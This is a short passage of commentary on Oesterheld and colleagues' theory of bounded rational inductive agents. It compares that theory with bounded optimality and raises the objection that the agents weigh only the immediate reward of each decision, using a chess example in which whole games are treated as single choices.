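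Oesterheld and colleagues compare their theory with bounded optimality. They argue that a designer can build a BRIA for almost any set of hypotheses, whereas finding a bounded-optimal program is generally hard and may lead the designer into the same paradoxes of self-reference. The tradeoff is that a BRIA has to behave sensibly only in the limit. They also say that no theory can give the best way to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem. This is true of usable general methods, but each machine and task still has a best program.

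The most obvious objection is that a BRIA considers only the reward for the current decision. A chess move may not show its benefit until forty moves later, and the theory doesn't cover planning that far ahead. One could treat each whole game as a single decision, with the available chess programs as the options and the result as the reward. The agent would then use the auction to learn which programs' reward estimates are reliable. But it would have to keep trying programs that had fallen short of their estimates, and the theory sets no limit on how many games it might lose while learning.
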